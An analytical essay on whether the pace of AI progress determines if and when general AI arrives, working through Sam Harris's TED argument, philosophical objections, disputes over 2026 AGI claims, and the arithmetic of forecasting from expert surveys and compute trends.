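# Does the rate of AI progress determine when general AI arrives?

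## The claim that the rate of progress does not matter

In a June 2016 talk at TEDSummit, the American neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris argued that people will sooner or later build general AI, and that the rate of AI progress does not affect whether this happens. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do the range of intellectual work that people can do. The video of the talk has had more than six million views on TED's website. Researchers and forecasters put considerable effort into measuring how fast AI systems improve and estimating whether the pace can last. If Harris is right, that work has no bearing on whether general AI will come.

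### Three assumptions and two doors

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris based his argument on three assumptions. He said that anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find a flaw in at least one of them.

Harris's first assumption was that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Engineers have already built machines that outperform people at narrow tasks. The human brain, which consists only of atoms, can think flexibly across many domains, which is what Harris means by general intelligence. He sees no reason why another arrangement of matter could not do the same. He had made the same point a year earlier in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, a short reply to the annual question of the website Edge. Harris (2015) wrote there that people "need only continue to produce better computers", and that they will do so unless they destroy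 themselves or die out some other way.

He also assumed that people will keep improving their machines, because intelligence is valuable. People want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer, understand economies and improve climate science, and better machines would help with all of these.

The remaining assumption is that humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence. Harris imagined intelligence as a line with a chicken at the low end, most people further along, and the mathematician John von Neumann further still. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that the line extends far past von Neumann.

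The physical view of intelligence makes general AI possible, and continued improvement is supposed to bring it about. The third assumption, about the distance between humans and the peak, concerns what happens afterwards, since general AI could arrive even if human ability were the ceiling. In *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on large-scale technological risks, Davey (2016) lists all three as grounds for thinking that superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, is inevitable. That stronger conclusion does need the third assumption.

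Harris defended the idea of continued improvement by describing two doors. Behind one, computer hardware and software stop getting better. He asked what could cause this, given how much people value intelligence and automation, and suggested a full-scale nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact. He concluded that something would have to destroy civilisation as we know it, because the halt would have to be permanent. Behind the other door, people keep improving their machines until they build some that are smarter than themselves. Those machines then begin to improve themselves, with the risk of what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

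The word "permanently" is important because it excludes temporary halts. A ten-year ban on building larger AI systems would not count as a stop, and neither would a depression that left research without enough money for a generation, provided that somebody resumed the work later. Under this claim, every history in which AI keeps improving, however slowly and with whatever gaps, belongs in the same category as the fastest one.

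Harris said the rate of progress doesn't matter because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". In his view, "we just need to keep going", even if progress isn't exponential and even without the continuation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

### Whether, when, and with how much warning

Just before those remarks, Harris concluded that as long as people go on building systems that behave more and more intelligently, they will "eventually" build general intelligence into machines, "unless we are interrupted". The word "eventually" sets no date, so the statement would be true whether general AI arrived in 2030 or 2930. Anyone who knows the argument only in print can easily miss this qualifier. TED published a shortened text of the talk in October 2016, *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*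 (Harris, 2016), which presents the two doors without the word "eventually" and without the lines on Moore's law and the rate of progress.

People who argue about general AI often treat three questions as one: whether it will arrive, when it will arrive, and how much warning there will be. Warning means the time between the first good evidence that general AI is close and the day it arrives. The amount of warning can vary even if the arrival date does not. Imagine two histories in which general AI arrives in 2060. In one, AI systems improve steadily from 2030 onwards, so anyone who plots the results can see roughly where they are heading, and people have up to thirty years' warning. In the other, progress is slight until 2058 and then very fast, so people have two years' warning.

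Harris's claim about the rate bears only on whether general AI arrives, not when. Even then, it assumes that continued improvement cannot level off below the human level, which is open to objection. Suppose AI systems must gain 100 more units of ability, on some scale, to count as general AI. They would get there in ten years at ten units a year, but would take a thousand years at one unit a decade. Both cases satisfy "we just need to keep going", but a government would probably plan for them differently.

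Harris did not claim to know when general AI will arrive. He criticized people who take comfort in a distant date, which is a separate argument about preparation. He did think speed would matter once general AI exists. He said electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers could do some 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. By the same arithmetic, he put a six-month lead over a competitor at 500,000 years. The figures are open to doubt, since raw switching speed is a poor guide to how fast a machine does research, but they show that his claim that the rate of progress does not matter applies only to the path up to general AI.

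### What goes into an arrival date

To replace "eventually" with a date, a forecaster needs four more concepts. The *threshold* is the level of ability at which a system counts as general AI under some stated definition. The *distance* is how far present systems are from that threshold, and the *rate of progress* is how much ability they gain per year. Distance and rate must be measured on the same scale. If a forecaster measures the distance in kinds of paid work that AI cannot yet do and the rate in points on a mathematics test, dividing one by the other gives no date. *Persistence* means that progress continues, at whatever rate, without a permanent stop. Of the four, Harris requires only persistence once the threshold is within reach in principle.

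Much of the gain in AI comes from *compute*, the number of calculations developers use to train, run and experiment with AI systems. Developers can add compute by buying more chips, buying better ones or running them for longer. They can also get more out of the compute they have through *algorithmic progress*, or better methods. If a new way of training reaches the same test score with half the calculations, a developer with a fixed budget is about as well off as if the budget had doubled. These two sources of progress can speed up or slow down separately. A chip shortage would limit compute, but researchers might still find better methods, though perhaps fewer if they had less compute for experiments.

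*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant factor, rather than a constant amount, in each equal period. The *doubling time* is how long the quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, while one that starts at 1 and gains 1 each year reaches 11. Harris is right that slow, constant growth also passes any fixed mark eventually, but the number of years needed can differ enormously. When the mark is many doublings away, a small error in the doubling time becomes a large error in the date. It also matters which quantity is doubling, because doubling the compute does not necessarily double ability.

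Another measure of AI ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes. In his talk, Harris instead uses "time horizon" to mean how many years away superintelligent AI is.

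### Where the threshold lies

None of this gives a date for general AI until someone specifies the threshold, and people openly disagree about where it is. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "artificial general intelligence" was once a term used in technical papers and that its meaning has shifted. The argument over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, illustrates the trouble this causes.

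Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* includes a more guarded remark, in which he said he thinks people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that it might be this model. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia chips, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026).

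OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still treated whether Astra meets this definition as an open question, and noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang tied his statement to a particular definition, test or standard of evidence.

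ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of AI benchmarks, defines general AI by learning and not by economic value. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and even the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. A model connects to the test through software called a harness. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests. How far a model appears to be from general AI under this definition therefore depends on the set-up as well as on the test.

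Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declined to take the result as proof of general AI. Both Live Science and Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* report that it declined because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic.

Marcus took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the system "pretty impressive" but expected it to do best where someone can verify the answers, and to have plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He would like to see it try the ten tasks from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. According to Diario TI, he guessed in a second post, on 6 September, that Astra might meet the criteria for one or two of them. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he also holds that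 Astra falls short of the conventional definitions of AGI.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses the critics of moving the goalposts and argues that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than general AI. This objection has some merit. If hardly any person could do a task, failing it is weak evidence that a system lacks the general abilities of people. But Marcus and Brundage at least wrote their list down in advance, whereas Huang gave no criteria.

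OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #197*, and the argument has continued over other systems. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. His threshold is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. By his own account, this leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. Elon Musk went further on 22 November 2026 and announced that superintelligence had arrived, two days after an Anthropic researcher said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive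 in about 20 hours.

Brockman would date the arrival of general AI to about September 2026. Mollick would put it slightly later than Fable 5.2, and someone who used LeCun's examples as the test would put it later still. How much later depends on the rate of progress. If AI systems improve quickly, they meet a strict threshold within months of meeting a lenient one, and the disagreement over definitions soon ends, but if they improve slowly, the gap could be decades.

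## Does continued progress guarantee arrival?

Harris rested his case on persistence alone: as long as people keep improving their machines, general AI will come. Written out as premises, including one that he relied on without stating it, the argument is:

1. A machine that meets the threshold for general AI is physically possible.
2. People will keep improving their AI systems unless something stops them permanently.
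3. Nothing will stop them permanently.
4. If improvement never stops permanently, it eventually reaches any level that is physically possible.
5. Therefore general AI will arrive.

Harris argued directly for premises 1 and 2. He thought a permanent stop was unlikely but possible, so he did not strictly commit to premise 3. He did not state premise 4, but his remark that any progress is enough depends on it. Premise 4 is false as it stands, because a quantity can keep rising forever without passing a given level.

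### Progress that stays below the threshold

Suppose researchers score AI systems on a scale where general AI is 100, and their method cannot take a system past 90. Starting from 0, they close half of the remaining gap to 90 every two years, so they reach 45, then 67.5, then 78.75. After *t* years the score is 90 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/2)), which rises every year but stays below 90, so it never reaches 100. The table compares this with a method whose ceiling is 110, where researchers also close half the gap every two years.

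| Year | Score, ceiling of 90 | Score, ceiling of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 55 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| 6 | 78.75 | 96.25 |
| 8 | 84.4 | 103.1 |
| 20 | 89.9 | 109.9 |

With the higher ceiling, the researchers pass 100 shortly before the end of the seventh year. If they closed half the gap only every twenty years, they would pass it after about 69 years. With the lower ceiling, they could work a hundred times as fast and still never pass it. In this example Harris is right that speed does not settle whether general AI arrives, but persistence does not settle it either. The ceiling does. (Slowing down is not fatal in itself, since gains that shrink gradually enough still add up past any mark.)

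Nobody could determine the ceiling from the early scores. A straight line through the scores of 45 in year two and 67.5 in year four would also reach 100 shortly before the end of year seven, but the actual scores never reach 100.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long dispute over curves of this kind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but he holds that a new technology then takes over and that the whole succession grows exponentially. Theodore Modis, who has spent much of his career fitting S-curves to data, thinks the growth Kurzweil describes is the middle of one larger S-curve. One of Modis's own forecasts suggests how hard it is to estimate where a curve will level off. From figures for the early 2000s, he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, though he called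 the forecast notional. In the United States, internet use is now about 92% and still rising.

Kurzweil's answer would help the researchers stuck below 90 only if a method with a higher ceiling exists and they can find it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered a similar trap, in which designers who improve a system by small steps reach a point where no small step improves it further. He thought this unlikely to hold them back, because there are many ways to vary a design and designers can also switch to a promising but quite different one. Chalmers was discussing progress beyond human ability, but his reasons also apply to progress towards it, where they make escape from the trap plausible but not guaranteed.

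Chalmers took diminishing returns more seriously. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation of machines, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to only about 21%, however many generations follow. He replied that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design, noting that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance.

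### What the human brain proves

A defender of Harris can reply that human brains are physical systems that already do the work in question, so the laws of nature allow a physical system to reach the threshold.

Chalmers built two arguments on this fact. In the first, he assumed that the brain is a machine. He argued that people will eventually be able to emulate it, simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximate its behaviour, and that the result would be human-level AI. In the second, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

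J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose rejected the starting point, holding that human thought goes beyond anything an ordinary computer can do. Chalmers answered that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system that exploits unusual quantum processes, which engineers could in principle exploit too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect imitation of human behaviour might lack understanding or consciousness, but this does not affect premise 1, because the threshold concerns the work a system can do. The remaining possibility is that something non-physical, which nobody could copy, helps steer the brain. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not think the matter entirely settled.

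Fisher and Severini go further and say that scientific proof cannot settle whether non-biological intelligence is possible. This seems too strong if general AI is defined by the range of work it can do, since a machine that did all of that work would show that it is possible.

So brains give good reason to accept premise 1, but they do not show that any given line of research leads to general AI. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but an inventor could not infer that his own wings would fly. To conclude that general AI will arrive, Chalmers also needed the premise that people will have the capacity to emulate a brain, which he supported partly by pointing to the steady progress of science.

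The existence of brains supports brain emulation more than any other line of research, because a sufficiently faithful copy of a brain would meet the threshold. Researchers who made ever more faithful copies would at least be moving toward that threshold. Developers did not build GPT-6 Astra or Claude by copying a brain neuron by neuron, so the existence of brains leaves open whether the methods behind these systems have a ceiling at 90, at 110 or much higher.

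Chalmers acknowledged a gap in the evolutionary argument too, since evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck that people could never reproduce. He also admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions that failed. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

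### Better at what?

Progress may level off before it reaches general AI, or researchers may be improving something that does not lead to general AI at all.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, warned of what he called the fallacy of the first step, which is to assume that once a computer can do something badly, it will do it well after some further development. He argued that getting a computer from not doing a task at all to doing it badly usually takes much less work than getting it from doing the task badly to doing it well.

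Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes how Bar-Hillel tested the idea on chess. For a talk in October 1967, he had prepared the example of a computer that plays its first six or seven moves well, which he said would not show that it would play the rest of the game well. The day before, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt already played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded in his talk that he had apparently been wrong. Later he went to MIT and played against the program himself. It made its moves by the book, each within a second or so, until he deliberately played a tenth move that no expert would recommend. The program ran for about a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he was clearly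 going to win.

Bar-Hillel was right about Greenblatt's program, yet thirty years after his talk IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. In chess, his warning turned out to be about how much progress remained, and therefore about when computers would play well. It was not a reason to think they never would.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the fallacy a more radical meaning. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition of it as the claim that research has been inching along a continuum with AI at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* (White, 2019) notes that Hubert had used a version of the line by 2007. In 2012 Hubert devoted a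 paper to the history of such fallacies.

A monkey climbing a tree does get nearer to the moon, by perhaps 20 metres out of some 384,000 kilometres, but no improvement in climbing will take it beyond the top of the tree. In the 2012 paper, Dreyfus argued that limited early success is no basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed. Calling an early result a first step assumes that later steps will complete the project.

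In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) complained that Dreyfus, in his earlier writings, took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. He also mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. The complaint about algorithms is fair, and it applies equally to optimists, who cannot rule out an obstacle merely because they have not thought of one.

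In *It's not Intelligence*, Peter Hankins responded to Harris's talk by asking what machines are getting better at, if they keep improving. He thought Harris had treated three different things as intelligence. Computation is the manipulation of numbers according to rules, and Hankins agreed that computers keep getting faster at it. Inventiveness is whatever allows people to design better machines. It depends on more than talent, since Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine in antiquity but lacked the metallurgy to make strong boilers. Agency means having desires, plans and intentions, and Hankins judged that AI had none at the time he wrote. He saw no reason why progress in one of the three should bring progress in the others.

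An average score can hide this problem. Suppose general AI requires a score of at least 100 on each of three abilities, and a system scores 400, 90 and 20. Its average is 170 even though it falls short on two abilities, and developers can keep raising the average forever by improving only its best ability.

A relation that Chalmers called *loose tracking* would rule this out. Ability G loosely tracks ability H if H reaches any given level, however high, once G increases enough. For premise 4 to hold, whatever developers are improving must track every ability that the threshold requires, at least up to the required level. Chalmers called the strength of such links "a substantive open question", though he suspected that many abilities would turn out to be connected.

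In 1965 Dreyfus said which tasks he thought computers could and could not do, so his views can be checked against recent systems. According to White's summary, he thought digital computers could fully handle simple association and games with a small number of explicit possibilities. He thought they could only partly handle chess, Go, and patterns whose regularities they would first have to discover. He considered some tasks impossible for them in principle, including telling from context what is essential, translating natural language, and finding structure in a problem that seems to have none.

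Computers have since beaten the best human players of chess and Go. GPT-6 Astra has done well at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, in which players have to discover the rules and goals. Language models now routinely translate idiomatic text and answer loosely worded questions. These results are strong evidence against the view that such tasks are impossible in principle for digital machines.

The record counts much less against Dreyfus's view of the research he was criticising, which was on programs that follow explicit rules for handling symbols. As Chalmers pointed out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a different sort of mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as connectionist networks do. Today's language models are neural networks in that connectionist tradition. Researchers got this far largely by taking up another method, so the record supports Harris if he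 means that people will keep searching, but not if he means that they need only continue with their current method.

Dreyfus's warning about extrapolation also matters less as systems approach general AI, because less progress remains to be predicted. It no longer applies if Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached general AI. But if Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun are right that more progress is needed, success at closed games is weak evidence that present methods will achieve it.

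### Between the two doors

Premises 2 and 3 are about what people will do. Harris's two doors leave out several possible histories.

In one of them, research never stops but gets steadily more expensive. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity across a range of fields halves about every 13 years. If societies held research effort constant, each 13-year period would bring half as much growth as the one before, and all future growth would add up to about 19 years' worth at the present pace. The estimate is not specific to AI, but it shows that total progress can be limited even if research effort stays constant. To avoid that limit, societies would have to keep increasing their research spending.

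Investors might also lose interest. This would merely delay general AI if somebody later resumed the work, but nobody would have a reason to resume it if narrow systems did everything people were willing to pay for.

People might also decide not to build general AI. A government could encourage AI for medicine and engineering while banning any system that came close to general ability. Its machines would keep improving forever, as Harris expects, but general AI would still not arrive. Chalmers doubted that such limits could last, because somebody would probably build more capable systems eventually.

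Chalmers made room for cases like these in the argument itself. His opening premise was that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" means within centuries and AI means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity to create other intelligent systems. He divided defeaters into two groups:

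- *Situational defeaters* are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money.
- *Motivational defeaters* include a lack of desire to build general AI and active efforts to prevent others from building it.

Chalmers was careful not to define a defeater as anything that would prevent the outcome, because that would make the conclusion almost empty. A method with a ceiling of 90 is not a defeater in his sense, because researchers using it lack the capacity in the first place. His qualification therefore repairs premise 3, which rules out a permanent stop, but does not resolve the difficulty with premise 4.

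Harris named only catastrophes as possible interruptions, whereas Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. When Chalmers discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, concluded that superintelligence is likely but not quite inevitable, and that how likely it is depends on how likely the defeaters are.

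Other writers made no such qualification. Fisher and Severini trace the language of inevitability to the science-fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict how machines would transform humanity, but that this was "not important" because the transformation was certain. Ten years later he added another reason, that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini call this position strong transformationalism. In the weak form, which they find in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 work, the outcome depends on whether technological trends continue and whether superintelligence is feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely to be met but held that neither could be guaranteed in advance. Harris's view falls between the two, since he treated arrival as practically certain but allowed for an interruption.

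Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who claims general AI is on the horizon must show, among other things, that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Harris has less to prove, because his argument does not need exponential progress.

Fisher and Severini's point about competition does bear on his argument. People who believe that general AI is inevitable have a strong incentive to build it before their rivals do. If it does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini suggest, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. Whether premise 2 is true, that people will keep improving their systems, then depends partly on how many people accept the conclusion, and the premise could fail if enough of them changed their minds.

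### Premises from which arrival does follow

Arrival does follow from a more modest set of premises:

1. At least one route leads from present methods to general AI, in a finite number of steps that are all within people's means.
2. People keep what they have learned and go on searching for the next step, and their yearly chances of finding it add up without limit.
3. Nothing stops the search permanently before they have taken the last step.

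None of these requires exponential growth or a single method that leads all the way to general AI. The condition on yearly chances replaces premise 4. If people have a 1% chance of finding the next step each year, the chance that they still lack it is about 37% after a century and under 1% after five centuries, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the yearly chance instead starts at 10% and halves every year, the yearly chances add up to only 20%, and the probability that nobody ever finds the step is about 81%, even if the search never ends.

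The existence of brains is evidence that there is some route to general AI, most directly through brain emulation. The successes of 2025 and 2026 support this for other methods, at least as far as those methods have already progressed. Neither kind of evidence shows that the search will continue until general AI arrives.

The rate of progress can affect whether general AI arrives at all. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 0.5% chance that a war or a lasting prohibition ends AI research for good. The probability that research continues long enough is about 90% if the remaining steps take 20 years, about 37% if they take 200 years, and less than 1% if they take 1,000 years. Slower progress leaves more time for a permanent stop, unless the risk of one is zero or quickly falls toward zero. In this example, faster progress would make arrival more likely, provided that the speed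 did not itself raise the yearly risk.

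## How speed and distance combine into a date

The time left until general AI arrives depends on the distance to the threshold and the rate of progress. Distance and rate combine differently under linear and exponential growth.

### Adding and doubling

Suppose first that AI systems gain a constant amount each year. The time to arrival, *T*, is then the distance *D* divided by the yearly gain *r*:

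*T* = *D* / *r*

Doubling the distance or halving the rate doubles the wait, so an error in either estimate changes the forecast in proportion. A forecaster who expects general AI in ten years and then learns that the threshold is 1,000 times further away must change the forecast to 10,000 years.

With exponential growth, what counts is the ratio between the level at the threshold, *B*, and the present level, *A*. The number of doublings between them is *N* = log₂(*B*/*A*), and if each doubling takes *d* years, then

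*T* = *N* × *d*

Raising the threshold a thousandfold adds about ten doublings, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. The addition is the same whether the forecaster had expected five doublings or fifty. Ten more doublings take 5.8 years at a doubling time of seven months and 3.3 years at four months. Both doubling times are within the range researchers have measured for time horizons.

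The table applies the two formulas to an imaginary AI system with a 50% time horizon of two hours. One forecaster puts the threshold at 2,000 hours, about a working year, and others put it higher.

| Threshold | Gain of 200 hours a year | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 10 years | 5.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 20,000 hours | 100 years | 7.8 years | 4.4 years |
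| 2,000,000 hours | 10,000 years | 11.6 years | 6.6 years |

In the top row, a forecaster who assumes a doubling time of four months when the true figure is seven gets the date wrong by two and a half years. Getting the threshold wrong by a factor of ten, at four months per doubling, shifts the date by only about one year. More generally, if *N* doublings remain, underestimating the doubling time by a factor of two shifts the date as much as underestimating the threshold by a factor of 2^*N*. That factor is about 1,000 with ten doublings left and about a million with twenty. With two left it is only four, so the definition of the threshold matters more relative to the speed, though by then neither error amounts to many years.

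A mistake about where AI stands today has the same effect as a mistake about the threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, gave an example in a 2026 discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. He and his colleagues had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, which left later figures well below their forecast. He said the slope of the line was still similar to what they had expected, but the whole line had moved down. Someone who saw only the shortfall could easily have mistaken it for slow progress.

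Changing the rate has a larger effect on a forecast. In a scenario from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 because compute grows more slowly. The delays are longer for longer tasks.

A doubling time can also combine several rates. The compute a developer can buy is its spending divided by the price of compute. If spending doubles every two years and the price halves every two and a half, the developer gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 doublings a year, or one about every 13 months. If spending then stops growing, compute grows only because the price is falling, and the wait for any given amount becomes 2.25 times as long. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares forecasts of these two rates, using a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much compute transformative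 AI would need. It concludes that the two rates could have "a significant bearing" on when people expect such AI, if they accept the model and its compute requirement.

### How much a vague threshold matters

If a lenient and a strict definition of general AI differ by a factor of 1,000, their dates are ten doublings apart. That gap is a little over three years at a doubling time of four months, but fifty years at a doubling time of five years.

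Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a Google DeepMind scale on which a system counts as "competent" AGI once it beats half of skilled humans, and as "expert" AGI once it beats 90% of them. DeepMind's 2025 update placed AI at the lower "emerging" level. At the start of 2026, the novelist Robin Sloan declared in *Winter Garden* that AGI was here and that nobody would ever know exactly when it had arrived or which company's model had been first.

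Definitions can matter far more than this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. At a steady doubling time of seven months, a quantity would double about 118 times in the 69 years between those dates, growing by a factor of more than 10^35. The two definitions are unlikely to be that far apart. Presumably the academics expected much slower progress, or did not answer the two questions consistently. Their answers also changed a great deal with the wording of the questions, which gives the second explanation some support.

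### Five per cent of the way in twenty years

Both formulas need a scale, and forecasters often have nothing better than an expert's impression of how far a field has come. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson tried to turn such impressions into a date. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and had just attended a conference on probability in AI. He guessed that his old area had covered about 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. At that rate, he concluded, human-level ability was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

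Over the next five years he put the question to other experts he met. He wanted them to judge their field as it was conceived twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define an area that happened to progress well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects the answers. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said computers had already passed human level at constraint satisfaction before the twenty years began.

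AI Impacts, the research group behind that page, later converted the answers into dates in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) (2020). The group divided the twenty years by the fraction covered, then subtracted the twenty years and the time since Hanson had asked. For someone who said 5% in 2012, that gives 400 − 20 − 8 = 372 years from 2020. The survey's median was also 372 years, which put human-level AI in 2392.

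AI Impacts asked a similar question in a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents judged the progress in their subfield since they had started working in it, rather than over a fixed twenty years.

| Respondents | Answers used | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
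| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years |

The extrapolations assume that progress continues at the average rate the respondents had seen, although 67% of those in the 2016 survey thought progress in their subfield was speeding up. They also assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If general AI needed every subfield to reach human level, robotic grasping alone would take nearly 2,000 years at Dollar's rate. If it needed only a few fast subfields to do so, it could come much sooner.

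Hanson's sample consisted of people with long experience, which explains part of the gap between 372 and 36 years. Steady exponential growth would lead veterans to give longer estimates even if everyone remembered the past accurately. If ability doubles every ten years and the threshold is four times the present level, the true wait is 20 years. A researcher who joined ten years ago has seen ability rise from half its present level, and would estimate another 60 years by extrapolating in a straight line. One who joined thirty years ago has seen it rise from an eighth of its present level, and would estimate 103 years. AI Impacts suggests a similar explanation, that most of the progress was recent, but also considers that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Eight veterans are too few to tell which explanation is right.

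Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that answers like those Hanson collected clashed with direct forecasts, which put human-level AI thirty or forty years away. She listed possible reasons, including the small sample and Hanson's conversational method, which might have encouraged people to agree with him. She also suggested that experts might be thinking of steady exponential growth without calling it "acceleration". The clash disappeared in the 2016 survey, at least for one wording of the question. When researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI, their median answer also implied 2056.

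### The compute behind the straight line

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argued that Hanson's method measures progress on the wrong scale. He compared it to tracking a $1 investment that grows by 10% a year. The investment reaches $1 billion in about year 217 and $10 billion in about year 241. An investor who measures progress in dollars is 10% of the way to $10 billion in year 217, and would expect to need about 2,170 years in total. An investor who counts factors of ten is 10% of the way in about year 24, when the account holds $10, and multiplying that time by ten gives the right date.

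Xu then asked what 372 more years at the old pace would involve. In the twenty years before Hanson's survey, the compute available to AI researchers had grown roughly a thousandfold. Experts who reported 5% progress were therefore reporting what a thousandfold increase had bought, so extending their rate means extending the growth in compute as well. Xu used two long-run trends:

- The world economy grows by 3.5% a year. Over 372 years that multiplies the money available for the largest training run by about 10^5.
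- The price of a calculation falls tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years that multiplies what a given sum can buy by about 10^48.

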